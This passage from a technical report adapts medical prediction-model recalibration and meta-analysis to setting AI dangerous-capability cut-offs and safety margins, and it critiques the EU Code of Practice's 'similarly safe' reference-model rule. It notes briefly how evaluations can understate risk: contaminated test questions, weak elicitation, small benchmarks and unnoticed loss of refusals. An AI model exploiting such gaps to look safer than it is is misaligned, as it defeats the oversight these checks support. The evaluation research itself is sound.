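which gives a 95% interval of 0.16 to 1.23. Dividing by 0.08 gives a fall of 8.7 points, with an interval of about 2 to 15 points. The new cut-off is about 61.5, and anything from about 55 to 68 is compatible with the trial.

That is a wide range for a safety decision. In *Substantial effective sample sizes were required for external validation studies*, Vergouwe, Steyerberg and colleagues (2005) suggest the usual minimum of 100 successes and 100 failures. If a third of the people in the trial succeeded, it would need 300 people to reach that minimum. The interval for the fall would then be about 6 to 12 points.

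The calculation also treats the old equation as exact and assumes that the two developers recruited equally skilled novices. If the second developer recruited better ones, d would include the effect of their extra skill. Giving the original family's model to another 60 people from the same pool would fix this. But if 12 of them succeeded, as predicted, the interval for d would widen to between −0.14 and 1.52, because both success rates would now be uncertain. The cut-off might then need anything from a 2-point rise to a 19-point fall.

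Closed testing is simple here because, with one tested model, it can update only the intercept. The likelihood ratio statistic is 5.8 on one degree of freedom (p = 0.016), so the procedure would adopt the new cut-off. With 18 successes instead of 20, the result would not be significant and the cut-off would stay at 70.2. If a family doubles the odds of success, a trial of 60 people will fail to detect this about a third of the time.

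This is a serious drawback for dangerous capabilities, because the procedure guards against changing a sound cut-off, when keeping an unsafe one is the worse mistake. A developer could instead estimate d after every trial, whether or not the estimate is significant, and consider the upper end of its interval when setting the cut-off. The weight a single trial's estimate deserves also depends on how much families generally vary.

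### What one tested model cannot show

The new cut-off of 61.5 relies on the old slope. Other slopes fit the trial's result equally well but give different cut-offs.

| Slope in the new family (invented) | Score at which risk is 20% |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 52.8 |
| 0.08, as in the original family | 61.5 |
| 0.12 | 64.4 |

More participants would not help the developer choose between these rows. If 2,000 out of 6,000 people succeeded using the same model, the interval for the cut-off would shrink to about 61 to 62, but only if the slope is assumed to be 0.08. If the slope is really 0.04, the large trial would make the developer very confident in a cut-off that is nearly nine points too high. Sloth's forecasts from a single small model have the same weakness.

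Nor can one model show whether the difference belongs to the whole family. With u for what all the family's models share and v for what is peculiar to one of them,

logit(p) = a + b × s + u + v,

and the trial estimates only the sum u + v. Perhaps the tested model explains laboratory techniques unusually well because of one batch of training examples, which the developer will not use again. The next version would then be less helpful at the same score. The opposite is just as possible, and then a cut-off based on the tested model would be unsafe for its successor.

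Suppose v varies between models of one family with a standard deviation of 0.5, another invented figure. The interval for u would then run from −0.42 to 1.81, and the change in the family's cut-off would range from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 23. Even with unlimited participants, the change would range from a rise of 4 points to a fall of 21.

A third of the tested model's users succeeded. That is over the 20% limit whatever the cause, so the model still needs stronger safeguards. The corrected cut-off matters for models that have not been through a trial.

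To estimate the slope, the developer has to test models with different scores. Say that a weaker model from the same family scores 50.2 and that 5 of another 60 people succeed with it. The slope is the difference in log odds divided by the difference in scores, 1.71 / 20 = 0.085, which is close to the original 0.08. But the 95% interval is 0.03 to 0.14, which covers every row of the table. The interval also ignores v, and a peculiarity of 0.5 in either model would shift the estimate by 0.025. The developer needs at least three models to see whether the family follows a line at all, and a few more to measure the scatter around it.

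Testing several models with a moderate number of people each is therefore usually better than testing one model with very many people. Older or smaller versions are useful for this if the developer trained them in much the same way. The original developer also needs results from a series of models, because a and b come from the same kind of data. Published uplift trials do not yet provide such a series, so for now the slope would have to come largely from expert judgement.

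### When a new intercept is not enough

Changing only the intercept works when the new population's odds differ from the predicted odds by the same factor at every level of risk. Ratna, Bhattacharya and McLernon (2023) describe a clear failure of this correction in *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth*. They took two models that predict the chance of having a baby through IVF, developed on treatments from 1999 to 2008, and tested them on 91,035 British women who began treatment between 2010 and 2016.

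The first predictor, for use before treatment, was almost exactly right on average (observed-to-expected ratio 1.01), but its calibration slope was 0.74, so its predictions were too extreme. A new intercept made no difference, since the average was already right. Ratna and colleagues re-estimated individual coefficients instead. The coefficient for injecting sperm directly into the egg fell from 0.216 to −0.006, which removed an apparent advantage over ordinary IVF. The other predictor, which also uses results from the first embryo transfer, had a slope of 0.68 and needed only logistic recalibration.

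Clinics had changed their methods between the two periods, transferring single embryos more often and freezing more of the rest. Some of the change in the coefficients may instead come from missing data, because the newer records had almost no values for two of the original predictors and the researchers had to fill them in statistically. A new way of training AI models could have a similar effect to the new clinical methods, by changing which skills accompany a high score.

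Changing only a model's intercept is often not enough. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* (Sim, Teece and colleagues, 2016) tested two stroke prediction models, each for two outcomes, on patients from a large trial. A new intercept was enough for only one of the four combinations, whose slope of 0.975 was already close to the ideal of 1. The other three had slopes of 0.47, 0.63 and 1.31 and needed logistic recalibration.

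The danger of setting an AI cut-off wrongly depends on the tested model's score. Suppose the new family's true slope is 0.12 in the earlier invented example, where the equation gave a cut-off of 70.2. The developer tests a model that scores 50.7, finds a success rate of 5%, as the equation predicts, and concludes that no correction is necessary. But the success rate in this family rises faster than the equation predicts, reaching 35% at the cut-off instead of 20%. To keep it at 20%, the cut-off should have been 63.7.

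If the tested model scores above the cut-off, the danger is that the true slope is flatter than assumed. With a true slope of 0.04 and a correct prediction at a score of 80, the risk at 70.2 would be 27%. An error in either direction matters less when the tested model's score is close to the cut-off. A model near the cut-off also succeeds more often than a weak one, which makes the estimate more precise.

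### Borrowing data from related populations

Keeping the old slope means borrowing data from the original population. In *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) compared this with relying on local data alone. They used data from 55,593 English patients diagnosed between 2004 and September 2012 to rebuild a model that predicts five-year survival with this lung disease, then tested it on people diagnosed over roughly the next two years. For each of the two regional tests, they excluded that region's patients from the original data.

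| New patients | Number | Predicted survival | Actual survival | Error in the intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All England | 10,907 | 76% | 79% | 0.28 |
| London | 1,492 | 75% | 81% | 0.46 |
| North East | 235 | 75% | 75% | 0.00 |

The model ranked patients reasonably well in all three groups, with an AUC close to 0.8. A new intercept brought the average error close to zero in each group. This was almost inevitable, because Elayan and colleagues tested the correction on the same patients they had used to make it, though they adjusted for this statistically.

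In the North East, fitting a new predictor without the old data gave worse results than keeping the old predictor. The new one, fitted only to the region's 235 patients, had a calibration slope of 0.29 and an AUC of 0.73, while the old one had a slope of 1.01 and an AUC of 0.79. The old predictor was already right on average there, and recalibrating it did no harm.

The researchers also tested the correction on later patients whose data had played no part in it. They treated everyone in the original data diagnosed from 2010 onwards as the new population and recalibrated to that group. The error in the intercept for the later patients was about 0.07, compared with 0.28 for the predictor that gave all years equal weight. A developer with trials of several generations of models could likewise use all of them to estimate the slope and only the latest to set the intercept.

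Simulations can show which method suits which kind of difference, because the researchers know how the populations truly differ. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2026), by several members of the same team, simulated pairs of populations, one the target and the other a related population to borrow from. It covered 2,592 scenarios, each repeated 200 times. Giving the borrowed equation a new intercept worked well when only the baseline risk differed. When one predictor had a stronger effect in the related population, the same method produced a median slope of only 0.75.

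In the harder scenario below, the populations differed in baseline risk, the effect of one predictor and patient characteristics. A quarter of the data came from the target population.

| Method | Median calibration slope | Range of the middle 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Target data only | 0.73 | 0.54 to 0.95 |
| Borrowed equation, new intercept | 0.75 | 0.66 to 0.83 |
| Borrowed equation, new intercept and slope | 1.00 | 0.74 to 1.29 |
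| All data, weighted by resemblance to the target | 0.81 | 0.69 to 0.93 |

Estimating only a new intercept gave similar results each time, but they were consistently wrong. Estimating a new slope as well gave results that were right on average, but any single result could be far too high or too low. An AI developer with two or three tested models from the new family has to choose between these methods. Estimating a new slope seems better when there is a specific reason to expect the slope to differ, such as a less noisy test or signs of contamination. Otherwise, the developer might keep the old slope and check how far the cut-off would move under a few other plausible slopes.

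Borrowing helped most when target data were scarce, as they will be for model families for a long time. It raised the AUC over using target data alone by 0.03 to 0.04 with the smallest samples, but by less than 0.01 with samples four times as large.

The simulation study recommends the weighting method when nobody knows how the populations differ. The method is harder to recommend for AI. In one scenario with very different patients, the weights on the related data all fell to zero, so that data went unused. In the North East, the method gave a slope of 0.77, when the unchanged predictor was already at 1.01. The method also relies on similarity in the recorded variables, which was a poor guide to calibration for the thrombosis predictor.

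### When to update again

A correction can go out of date, just as the original predictor can. Ogero, Ndiritu and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality*, recalibrated a Malawian predictor of death from childhood pneumonia for 20 Kenyan hospitals. Its intercept had been too low by 0.81. Recalibration on patients from 2014 to 2018 cut the error to 0.04, but the error rose to 0.13 among patients from 2019 to 2021. The later children were sicker, and 24% of them had a severe lack of oxygen, compared with 13% before. Most of the benefit lasted, since an error of 0.13 puts the predicted odds off by 14%, while the original error put them off by more than a factor of two.

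Frequent updates help only if each one is small. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) worked through six years of American lung transplant data in order. After each quarter, they updated a model that predicted death within a year. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

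| Strategy | Brier score | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| New intercept | 0.113 | 0.76 |
| New intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.77 |
| Closed testing | 0.116 | 0.12 |
| Re-estimate everything | 0.118 | 0.02 |

Revision meant re-estimating all 15 of the predictor's numbers from one quarter's data, which included about 60 deaths. The resulting predictions were so extreme that they were no better overall than the unchanged predictor's. Closed testing sometimes selected revision, which made its predictions worse. When Schnellinger and colleagues included the previous seven quarters' data in each revision, the calibration slope of the revised predictor recovered to 0.76. AI developers should likewise keep their earlier trials in the calculation unless they have reason to think those results no longer apply.

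A fixed schedule for rechecking the cut-off suits transplants because they happen at a steady rate. AI models change in jumps, so a developer can instead list in advance the changes that should prompt a new check.

| Change | What it may affect | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New training recipe, such as different data, more reinforcement learning or distillation | Intercept and slope | Run a new trial near the cut-off, and a second at another score if possible |
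| New tools in the product | What a user achieves at a given score | Run a new trial |
| New scaffold, token budget or grader in the test | The score of an unchanged model | Retest the models from earlier trials under the new conditions |
| Leaked test questions | The scores of models trained after the leak | Replace the questions and retest the earlier models |
| New limit on acceptable risk | p* only | Recalculate the cut-off |
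| New definition of harm | The outcome itself | Collect new data |

A new training recipe is the most important of these, because it can change all the conditions the old equation depends on. A developer might reasonably treat the result as a new family even if the product keeps its name. A new risk limit, by contrast, requires no new data. If the second developer in the invented example lowered its limit from 20% to 10%, its cut-off would fall from 61.5 to 51.4.

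When test conditions change, the trial results remain valid because people used the same models, but the models' test scores are out of date. Rerunning the test on all of those models updates the scores without another trial.

Even without a known change, the cut-off should be checked when a new model scores just below it, because a small error would decide which safeguards the model gets. It should also be checked when a trial result falls outside the range that the current equation predicts. The trials should run with the safeguards switched off. Otherwise, working safeguards would make the model look less dangerous, and the cut-off would be raised as a result.

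## Estimating how far a new family may deviate

A developer that borrows a cut-off before running its own uplift trial has no results to correct it with. It can still estimate how much other model families differed from each other and lower the cut-off to allow for a difference of that size. Medical statisticians estimate such differences by treating each hospital or study in their data as if it were new.

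### Leaving out one site at a time

Suppose researchers have patient records from ten hospitals. They fit a predictor to nine hospitals and test it on the tenth, then repeat this until they have tested on each hospital once. This method, called internal-external cross-validation, produces ten external validations, and the researchers can still fit the final predictor to all the data. *Developing clinical prediction models* mentions predictors for HIV patients that researchers tested this way, leaving out Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and Malawi in turn.

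Ordinary cross-validation leaves out random patients, so it tests only reproducibility. It is equivalent to leaving out whole sites only if patients are interchangeable between sites, according to *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies and large clustered data* (de Jong, Moons and colleagues, 2021).

Leaving out sites reveals only the kinds of difference that the data contain, and *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* warns that this method does not guarantee good predictions in settings that none of the sites represent. The Wells score for deep vein thrombosis was developed on hospital outpatients, and 3% of those it rated low-risk had a clot. In primary care, 12% of low-risk patients had one, according to Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*. Leaving out one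 hospital at a time might well have missed this difference, because every hospital would have seen the same kind of patient.

### Why a good average is not enough

To summarise the results from all the sites, statisticians use random-effects pooling. Let y_i be the error measured at site i, such as its calibration-in-the-large. Then

y_i = θ_i + e_i, where θ_i ~ Normal(μ, τ²).

Here θ_i is the true error at that site and e_i is chance variation from the limited number of patients. The true errors have mean μ and standard deviation τ. The estimate of μ is a weighted average in which each site has weight 1 / (s_i² + τ²), where s_i is its standard error. If τ is large, small and large sites get similar weights, because even a very large site provides information about only one θ.

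A confidence interval shows how precisely the data determine the average, μ. A hospital that wants to adopt the predictor needs a prediction interval for its own θ. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter proposed the usual formula in 2009, in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*:

μ ± t × √(τ² + SE(μ)²).

The multiplier t comes from a t distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom, where K is the number of sites. It is larger than the usual 1.96 to allow for uncertainty in τ.

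Riley and colleagues describe another predictor of deep vein thrombosis, tested on 10,014 patients in 12 studies. The pooled ratio of expected to observed cases (the inverse of O/E) was 1.02 (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.32), so on average the predictor predicted almost the right number of cases. But the prediction interval ran from 0.38 to 2.72, so in a new population it might predict anywhere from little more than a third of the true number of cases to nearly three times as many. An estimated 97% of the variation between the studies' results reflected real differences rather than chance.

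De Jong and colleagues give results for individual studies. They grouped the same patients into 11 studies and used a similar equation, based on cancer history, recent surgery and calf swelling. The table shows, for six of the studies, the actual risk of a patient whose predicted risk is 20%.

| Study left out | Calibration-in-the-large | Actual risk when the prediction is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.06 | 42% |
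| 8 | 0.51 | 29% |
| 9 | 0.12 | 22% |
| 6 | 0.00 | 20% |
| 1 | −0.44 | 14% |
| 7 | −0.93 | 9% |

The average over the 11 studies was 0.03 because the overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The COVID-19 model's results varied just as widely between hospitals. An AI cut-off that is right on average for ten developers could likewise be far too high for one of them.

### Leaving out one model family

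With AI models, the procedure would go as follows:

1. Run the same uplift trial on models from several families, and test all the models under the same conditions.
2. Set aside every model from one family, including its fine-tuned versions.
3. Using only the other families, choose the test questions, estimate their difficulty and fit the equation that links scores to success rates.
4. Use the equation to predict the success rates of the models set aside, and record the error in the intercept.
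5. Put the family back and repeat with the next one.
6. Calculate the average error and the standard deviation between families, τ.

Evaluators could easily overlook how the questions in step 3 were chosen. If models from the held-out family were used to choose them, the test would not show how a new family would do. In the grammar benchmark *M-GATE*, leaving a developer's model out of the selection barely changed the scores of that developer's other models for OpenAI and Google, but it raised them by 0.12 for Meta and by 0.07 for DeepSeek and xAI, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

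Nobody can yet follow all six steps for dangerous capabilities, because no published uplift trial compares several families. Researchers have, however, tested predictions of ordinary benchmark scores on families left out of the data. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) used models' scores on five benchmarks to predict their scores on the rest, in 11 collections of results. In eight collections, predictions were worse for an unseen family than for randomly chosen unseen models. The share of variation explained fell from 0.48 to 0.37 with Epoch AI's data, and from 0.72 to 0.38 with one of Stanford's HELM collections. These comparisons are rough, because Smola averaged over families for one type of test and over individual scores for the other.

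Other results are more encouraging. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) left out each of the Qwen3, DeepSeek, Falcon3 and Gemma-2 families in turn and predicted its performance on tasks involving images. Most models were close to the predicted curves, though a few were noticeably off. Errors can also vary by family, as they did in Sloth's forecasts.

Developers could use these methods now to predict the result of an expensive automated test, such as a long hacking exercise, from the results of cheap ones. The resulting τ would probably be too small for a safety margin, because it would omit differences in how much equally capable models help a person.

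### Turning the spread into a safety margin

Take the invented equation from the previous section, logit(p) = −7 + 0.08 × s, where p is the chance that a novice completes the proxy task and s is the model's score. With a risk limit of 20%, the cut-off was 70.2. Now suppose the equation describes the average family, and a new family's intercept differs from it by an unknown amount u:

logit(p) = −7 + 0.08 × s + u.

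If u is positive, the cut-off should be lower by u / 0.08 points. The developer doesn't know u, so it chooses a margin large enough for 95% of new families. The margin is one-sided because a family that is safer than average causes no danger.

Let τ be 0.5, another invented figure, and ignore sampling error within each family. The average of K families then has a standard error of τ / √K, and the margin is

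t × √(τ² + τ² / K) / b.

Five families leave 3 degrees of freedom, for which the 95th percentile of the t distribution is 2.353. The square root is √(0.25 + 0.05) = 0.548, so the margin is 2.353 × 0.548 / 0.08 = 16.1 points.

| Families | t | Square root | Margin | New cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.353 | 0.548 | 16.1 | 54.1 |
| 20 | 1.734 | 0.512 | 11.1 | 59.1 |
| Unlimited | 1.645 | 0.500 | 10.3 | 59.9 |

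Data on more families would therefore reduce the margin by at most six points. The remaining ten come from real differences between families. At a score of 54.1, an average family's users would succeed about 6% of the time, but a new family's users might succeed much more often.

The 16-point figure is itself uncertain because it uses K − 2 degrees of freedom. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) points out that this choice has no convincing theoretical basis. In this simplified example, K − 1 would be exact and would give 14.6 points. Some software uses the normal distribution by default, which would give only 11.3 points.

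The estimate of τ is a bigger problem. If five families have a standard deviation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be from 0.3 to 1.4. De Jong and colleagues warn that no available method reliably estimates variation between fewer than ten groups. In simulations with five studies, Mátrai and colleagues found that intervals meant to cover 95% of true effects covered more than 99% in most cases and only 20–60% in a few. A margin based on five families would similarly tend to be too wide, but sometimes much too narrow.

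The margin also leaves out differences in slope and between models of the same family. If individual models vary around their family's average with a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the previous section, a new model needs a margin of 14.5 points even with unlimited families.

### Families that learn from each other

The formula assumes that families are independent draws from one population. Cai and colleagues also modelled families as random draws, but they caution that their families are a convenient grouping and not a random sample of all possible families. Smola calculated no intervals for held-out families because they are "few and not exchangeable".

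Developers train on much of the same web text, hire each other's staff and sometimes train on each other's outputs. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they used to improve their own models. OpenAI has also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) reports that some prominent American developers, in turn, build products on Chinese open models.

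Models from different developers also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in one dataset, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or architecture, and between more accurate models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models are scored against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even if neither had learned anything from the other.

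If the existing families resemble each other more than a new family resembles them, the margin will be too small. Suppose the true τ is 0.5, but half of the variance comes from a component that has the same value in all 20 existing families. That component adds nothing to the differences between them, so their standard deviation would be about 0.35, which gives a margin of 7.9 points instead of 11.1. A new family whose developer worked independently would then exceed the risk limit at the cut-off about 16% of the time instead of 5%.

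As a precaution, evaluators can treat related families as a single group and leave them out together. If two of the five families in the example were closely related, only four groups would remain, and the margin would grow from 16 to 20 points. Evaluators can't always tell from public information which families are related, but they can compare the models' outputs. *PhyloLM* (2024) adapts methods for tracing the ancestry of species to measure a "genetic distance" between models. This distance predicted about 48% of the variation in benchmark performance.

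The medical evidence is mixed on whether a developer could avoid a wide margin by borrowing the equation of the most similar family. *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance* (Snell, Hua and colleagues, 2016) reports a τ of 0.53 for the thrombosis predictor with the average intercept, and 0.27 with the intercept from the study with the most similar share of thrombosis cases. But finding that study required knowing how many of the new patients had a clot, and a developer without a trial has no equivalent information.

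For a breast cancer predictor, Snell and colleagues borrowed the baseline risk from the nearest country, which required no outcome data. The calibration slope then varied more between countries (τ = 0.31) than it did with an average baseline (τ = 0.22). Borrowing from the developer with the most similar architecture could be just as unhelpful.

### How costs set the acceptable risk

A 95% margin accepts a 5% chance that a model at the cut-off is over the risk limit. Whether 5% is reasonable depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Call a model dangerous if more than 20% of novices succeed with it, and let q be the chance that a given model is dangerous. Let M be the cost of leaving a dangerous model without stronger safeguards and F the cost of adding them to a safe one. Adding safeguards is better on average when

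q × M > (1 − q) × F, which means q > F / (F + M).

If a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for q is 1/20, or 5%. A higher ratio requires a wider margin, as this table shows for the same invented equation.

| Cost of a missed danger, relative to a false alarm | Acceptable chance of danger | Margin, 5 families | Margin, 20 families | Margin, unlimited families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
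| 4 | 20% | 6.7 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| 19 | 5% | 16.1 | 11.1 | 10.3 |
| 99 | 1% | 31.1 | 16.3 | 14.5 |

With few families, the margin grows very quickly as the acceptable chance of missing a danger falls, because a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has heavy tails. A developer that considers a missed danger 99 times as bad as a false alarm therefore has a strong reason to gather data from more families.

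Medical decision analysts use the same costs to compare whole rules. Their measure, net benefit, is the share of cases that a rule correctly flags minus a penalty for false alarms:

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × q* / (1 − q*),

where N is the number of cases and q* is the acceptable chance of danger. The fraction q* / (1 − q*) equals F / M, so at a cost ratio of 19, each false alarm cancels one-nineteenth of a correct flag. A rule that flags nothing has a net benefit of 0.

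In this invented example, 10 of 100 models are dangerous.

| Rule | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Net benefit, ratio of 4 | Net benefit, ratio of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off without a margin | 6 | 6 | 0.045 | 0.057 |
| Cut-off with a margin | 10 | 40 | 0.000 | 0.079 |
| Flag every model | 10 | 90 | −0.125 | 0.053 |

The margin catches four more dangerous models but adds 34 false alarms. This is worthwhile at a ratio of 19, but at a ratio of 4 using the margin is no better than flagging nothing. Evaluators can calculate net benefit only for models whose danger they know, so for now they would need simulations or uplift trials on many models.

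The cost ratio is a value judgement, and developers may not be the best people to make it. The developer bears most of the cost of a false alarm, through delays and lost customers, while a missed danger would mainly harm other people. A company that counted only its own losses would choose too narrow a margin. This is a good argument for letting a regulator set the ratio. The regulator would also have to count the harm false alarms do to users, such as biologists whose legitimate questions a filter blocks.

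### When the margin catches nearly every model

A margin of 16 points may leave few models below the cut-off. If most new models score between 55 and 70, a cut-off of 54.1 flags all of them, and the test no longer helps decide which need safeguards. Developers would have little reason to run it, and those with safe models would add safeguards they don't need.

But the width of the margin reflects how little anyone knows about the new family, and the developer can learn more by running a trial. The result also has to be weighed against what other families suggest. If a trial puts the error in the intercept at d, with standard error SE, and the average family has no error, the best estimate of u is

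w × d, where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²),

and the standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty is √w × SE. A small trial has a large SE, so its result counts for less.

Suppose data from many other families have established that τ is 0.5. If 60 people use a model that scores 70.2 and 12 succeed, as predicted, then d is 0, SE is 0.32 and w is 0.71, and the trial cuts the margin from 10.3 points to 5.6. With 300 people and 60 successes, the margin would be 2.9 points. These figures again ignore peculiarities of the tested model.

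In the previous section's trial, 20 of the 60 people succeeded, so d was 0.69. Now w is 0.77 and the best estimate of u is 0.53, which lowers the cut-off by 6.7 points instead of 8.7. Allowing for the remaining uncertainty brings the total to 11.6 points. This is slightly more than the margin before the trial because the developer, though more certain than before, has learned that its family is riskier than average.

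Medical results also support local testing. When Snell and colleagues re-estimated the thrombosis predictor's intercept in each new study, τ fell from 0.53 to 0.008, although they measured the improvement on the same patients they had used to make the correction. For the breast cancer predictor, local recalibration raised the estimated probability of good performance in a new country from 0.22 to 0.67.

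The objection still has force when trials are expensive. Many small developers can't afford a laboratory trial like Active Site's, so they would have to add safeguards to every model in the margin. Cheaper computer-based trials could help them if the threat is mostly computer-based, as with some cyberattacks. For any developer, a trial is most useful on a model that scores between the lowered cut-off and the original one, here 54.1 and 70.2, because the result is most likely to change which safeguards that model gets.

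## Rules that let one model's assessment stand for another's

A developer that has not run an uplift trial can instead argue that its new model is no more dangerous than one already assessed. The clearest legal rule allowing this argument is Appendix 2 to the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI.

The code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts wrote it to help developers comply with the AI Act, and the Commission considers it an adequate way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. For companies that have not signed, the code still informs how the Commission judges their alternative ways of complying, according to GovAI.

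The experts who led the drafting assumed that the safety chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 developers. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the AI Act's compute threshold within a few years. Many of those models will be well behind the frontier, and Appendix 2 could spare their developers some of the assessment work.

### The EU's test for a similarly safe model

The test covers one risk at a time, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The developer first chooses a safe reference model, which must meet three requirements:

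- It went on the market before the code came out on July 10, 2025, or its developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
- The developer making the comparison has "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's architecture, capabilities, behavioural tendencies, safeguards and conditions of use, such as access to tools.
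- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three further conditions:

1. The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on light-weight benchmarks of both general capability and the dangerous capability. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
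3. There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

A model that passes is free of several duties.

| Duty | When it falls away |
|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders before release | For each risk on which the model is similarly safe |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | For each risk on which the model is similarly safe |
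| An updated report to the AI Office every six months | If the model is similarly safe on every risk its developer identified |
| A published summary of the report | If the model is similarly safe |

The developer still has to identify risks, run its own evaluations, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison. But most of the waived duties would let outsiders discover if the comparison was wrong.

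If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete everything it skipped. The new model can apparently stay on the market in the meantime, unless the developer concludes that the risk has become unacceptable.

The exception for older reference models is generous. Developers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so until then a model could serve as a reference before anyone has assessed it under the code. These models have been in public use for over a year without a known catastrophe, but that is weak evidence about rare disasters.

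### What the three conditions assume

Each condition relies on an assumption about the links from score to capability and from capability to harm.

| Condition | What it assumes | How the assumption could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scores no higher | Equal scores mean equal capability | The reference model saw the test questions in training, so its score overstates its ability |
| No materially different scenario | Equally capable models help the same people do the same things | The new model comes with tools for planning laboratory work |
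| No known differences | Neither link differs in a way that the developer knows about | Nobody has looked for a difference |

The second condition covers general capability as well as the dangerous capability. This partly addresses a warning in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, that a model can be behind the frontier on general benchmarks and still be dangerous in a particular field.

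However, an equally capable model would almost never meet the condition if it were taken literally. Two identical models would each come out ahead on about half of all benchmarks by luck. With ten independent benchmarks, the new model would have a (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%, chance of not being ahead on any of them. Real models are also uneven. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was far behind Opus 4.6 overall but slightly ahead on all three mathematics benchmarks. The condition is therefore easy to apply to a clearly weaker model, but for a nearly equal one the outcome depends on how large an increase the developer considers minor.

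A developer that treated every statistically insignificant difference as negligible would find the condition easier to meet with fewer questions, because small tests can miss real differences. If both models answered 60% of 200 questions correctly, the new model's true accuracy could still be about 8 points higher than the reference model's, at 95% confidence.

Drug researchers avoid this problem with non-inferiority trials, where they must show that any disadvantage of a new drug is smaller than a limit chosen in advance. A rule could likewise require an AI developer to show that its model scores at most 2 points higher than the reference model. If the two models scored the same, this would take about 3,250 questions, or fewer if the developer compared the models question by question.

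Nor do equal scores mean much once both models have saturated the test.

The code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, at least as good as what people misusing the model could achieve. This should stop refusals or a poor scaffold from lowering the new model's score. Having one team test both models under the same conditions would be safer still, but the code does not explicitly require this.

The third condition is the weakest, because a developer can meet it by not knowing about a difference. SecureBio, an outside tester, found one such difference in GPT-6.2 Astra, whose first version no longer refused requests about DNA synthesis screening that earlier checkpoints had refused. A change like this might go unnoticed in a model that counted as similarly safe, because its developer would not have to let outsiders test it.

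### How far visibility and a safety margin help

The requirement that a developer have visibility into the reference model is meant to prevent it from passing the test just because it doesn't know how the two models differ. The requirement helps most with differences that appear in technical documents, such as a new architecture or a missing safeguard. It does little to show how much each model helps a novice in a laboratory, because even the model's own developer can't find that out without a trial.

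The code assumes that developers have sufficient visibility into all their own models. This assumption is reasonable with regard to access, but a new training recipe can make a company's next model behave like one from a different family.

The code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for the remaining uncertainty, but gives no figure and no method of calculating one. The invented equation from the previous sections, in which the log odds of a novice's success rise by 0.08 per point, gives a rough idea of how wide the margin might need to be. Suppose again that the intercept varies between families with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a new model from another family has the same score as the reference model, and nothing else is known, it is equally likely to be more or less dangerous than the reference.

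Both families can deviate from the average, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.707. To be 95% sure that the new model is no more dangerous than the reference, the developer would need it to score lower by

1.645 × 0.707 / 0.08 = 14.5 points.

This is more than the 10.3 points needed when the developer knows the average of many families, because a single reference model might be unusually safe for its score. If the reference model comes from the same family, the family differences cancel out, leaving only the differences specific to each of the two models.

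Errors would also build up if a similarly safe model could itself become a reference. The code's wording suggests that it can't, since such a model has not completed the full assessment, but the code does not expressly forbid it. Suppose each of ten successive models scored one point higher than the last, and each developer dismissed the increase as minor. If 20% of novices succeeded with the original reference, about 36% would succeed with the tenth model. Comparing every model with the original would prevent this buildup.

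### Closed and open-weight reference models

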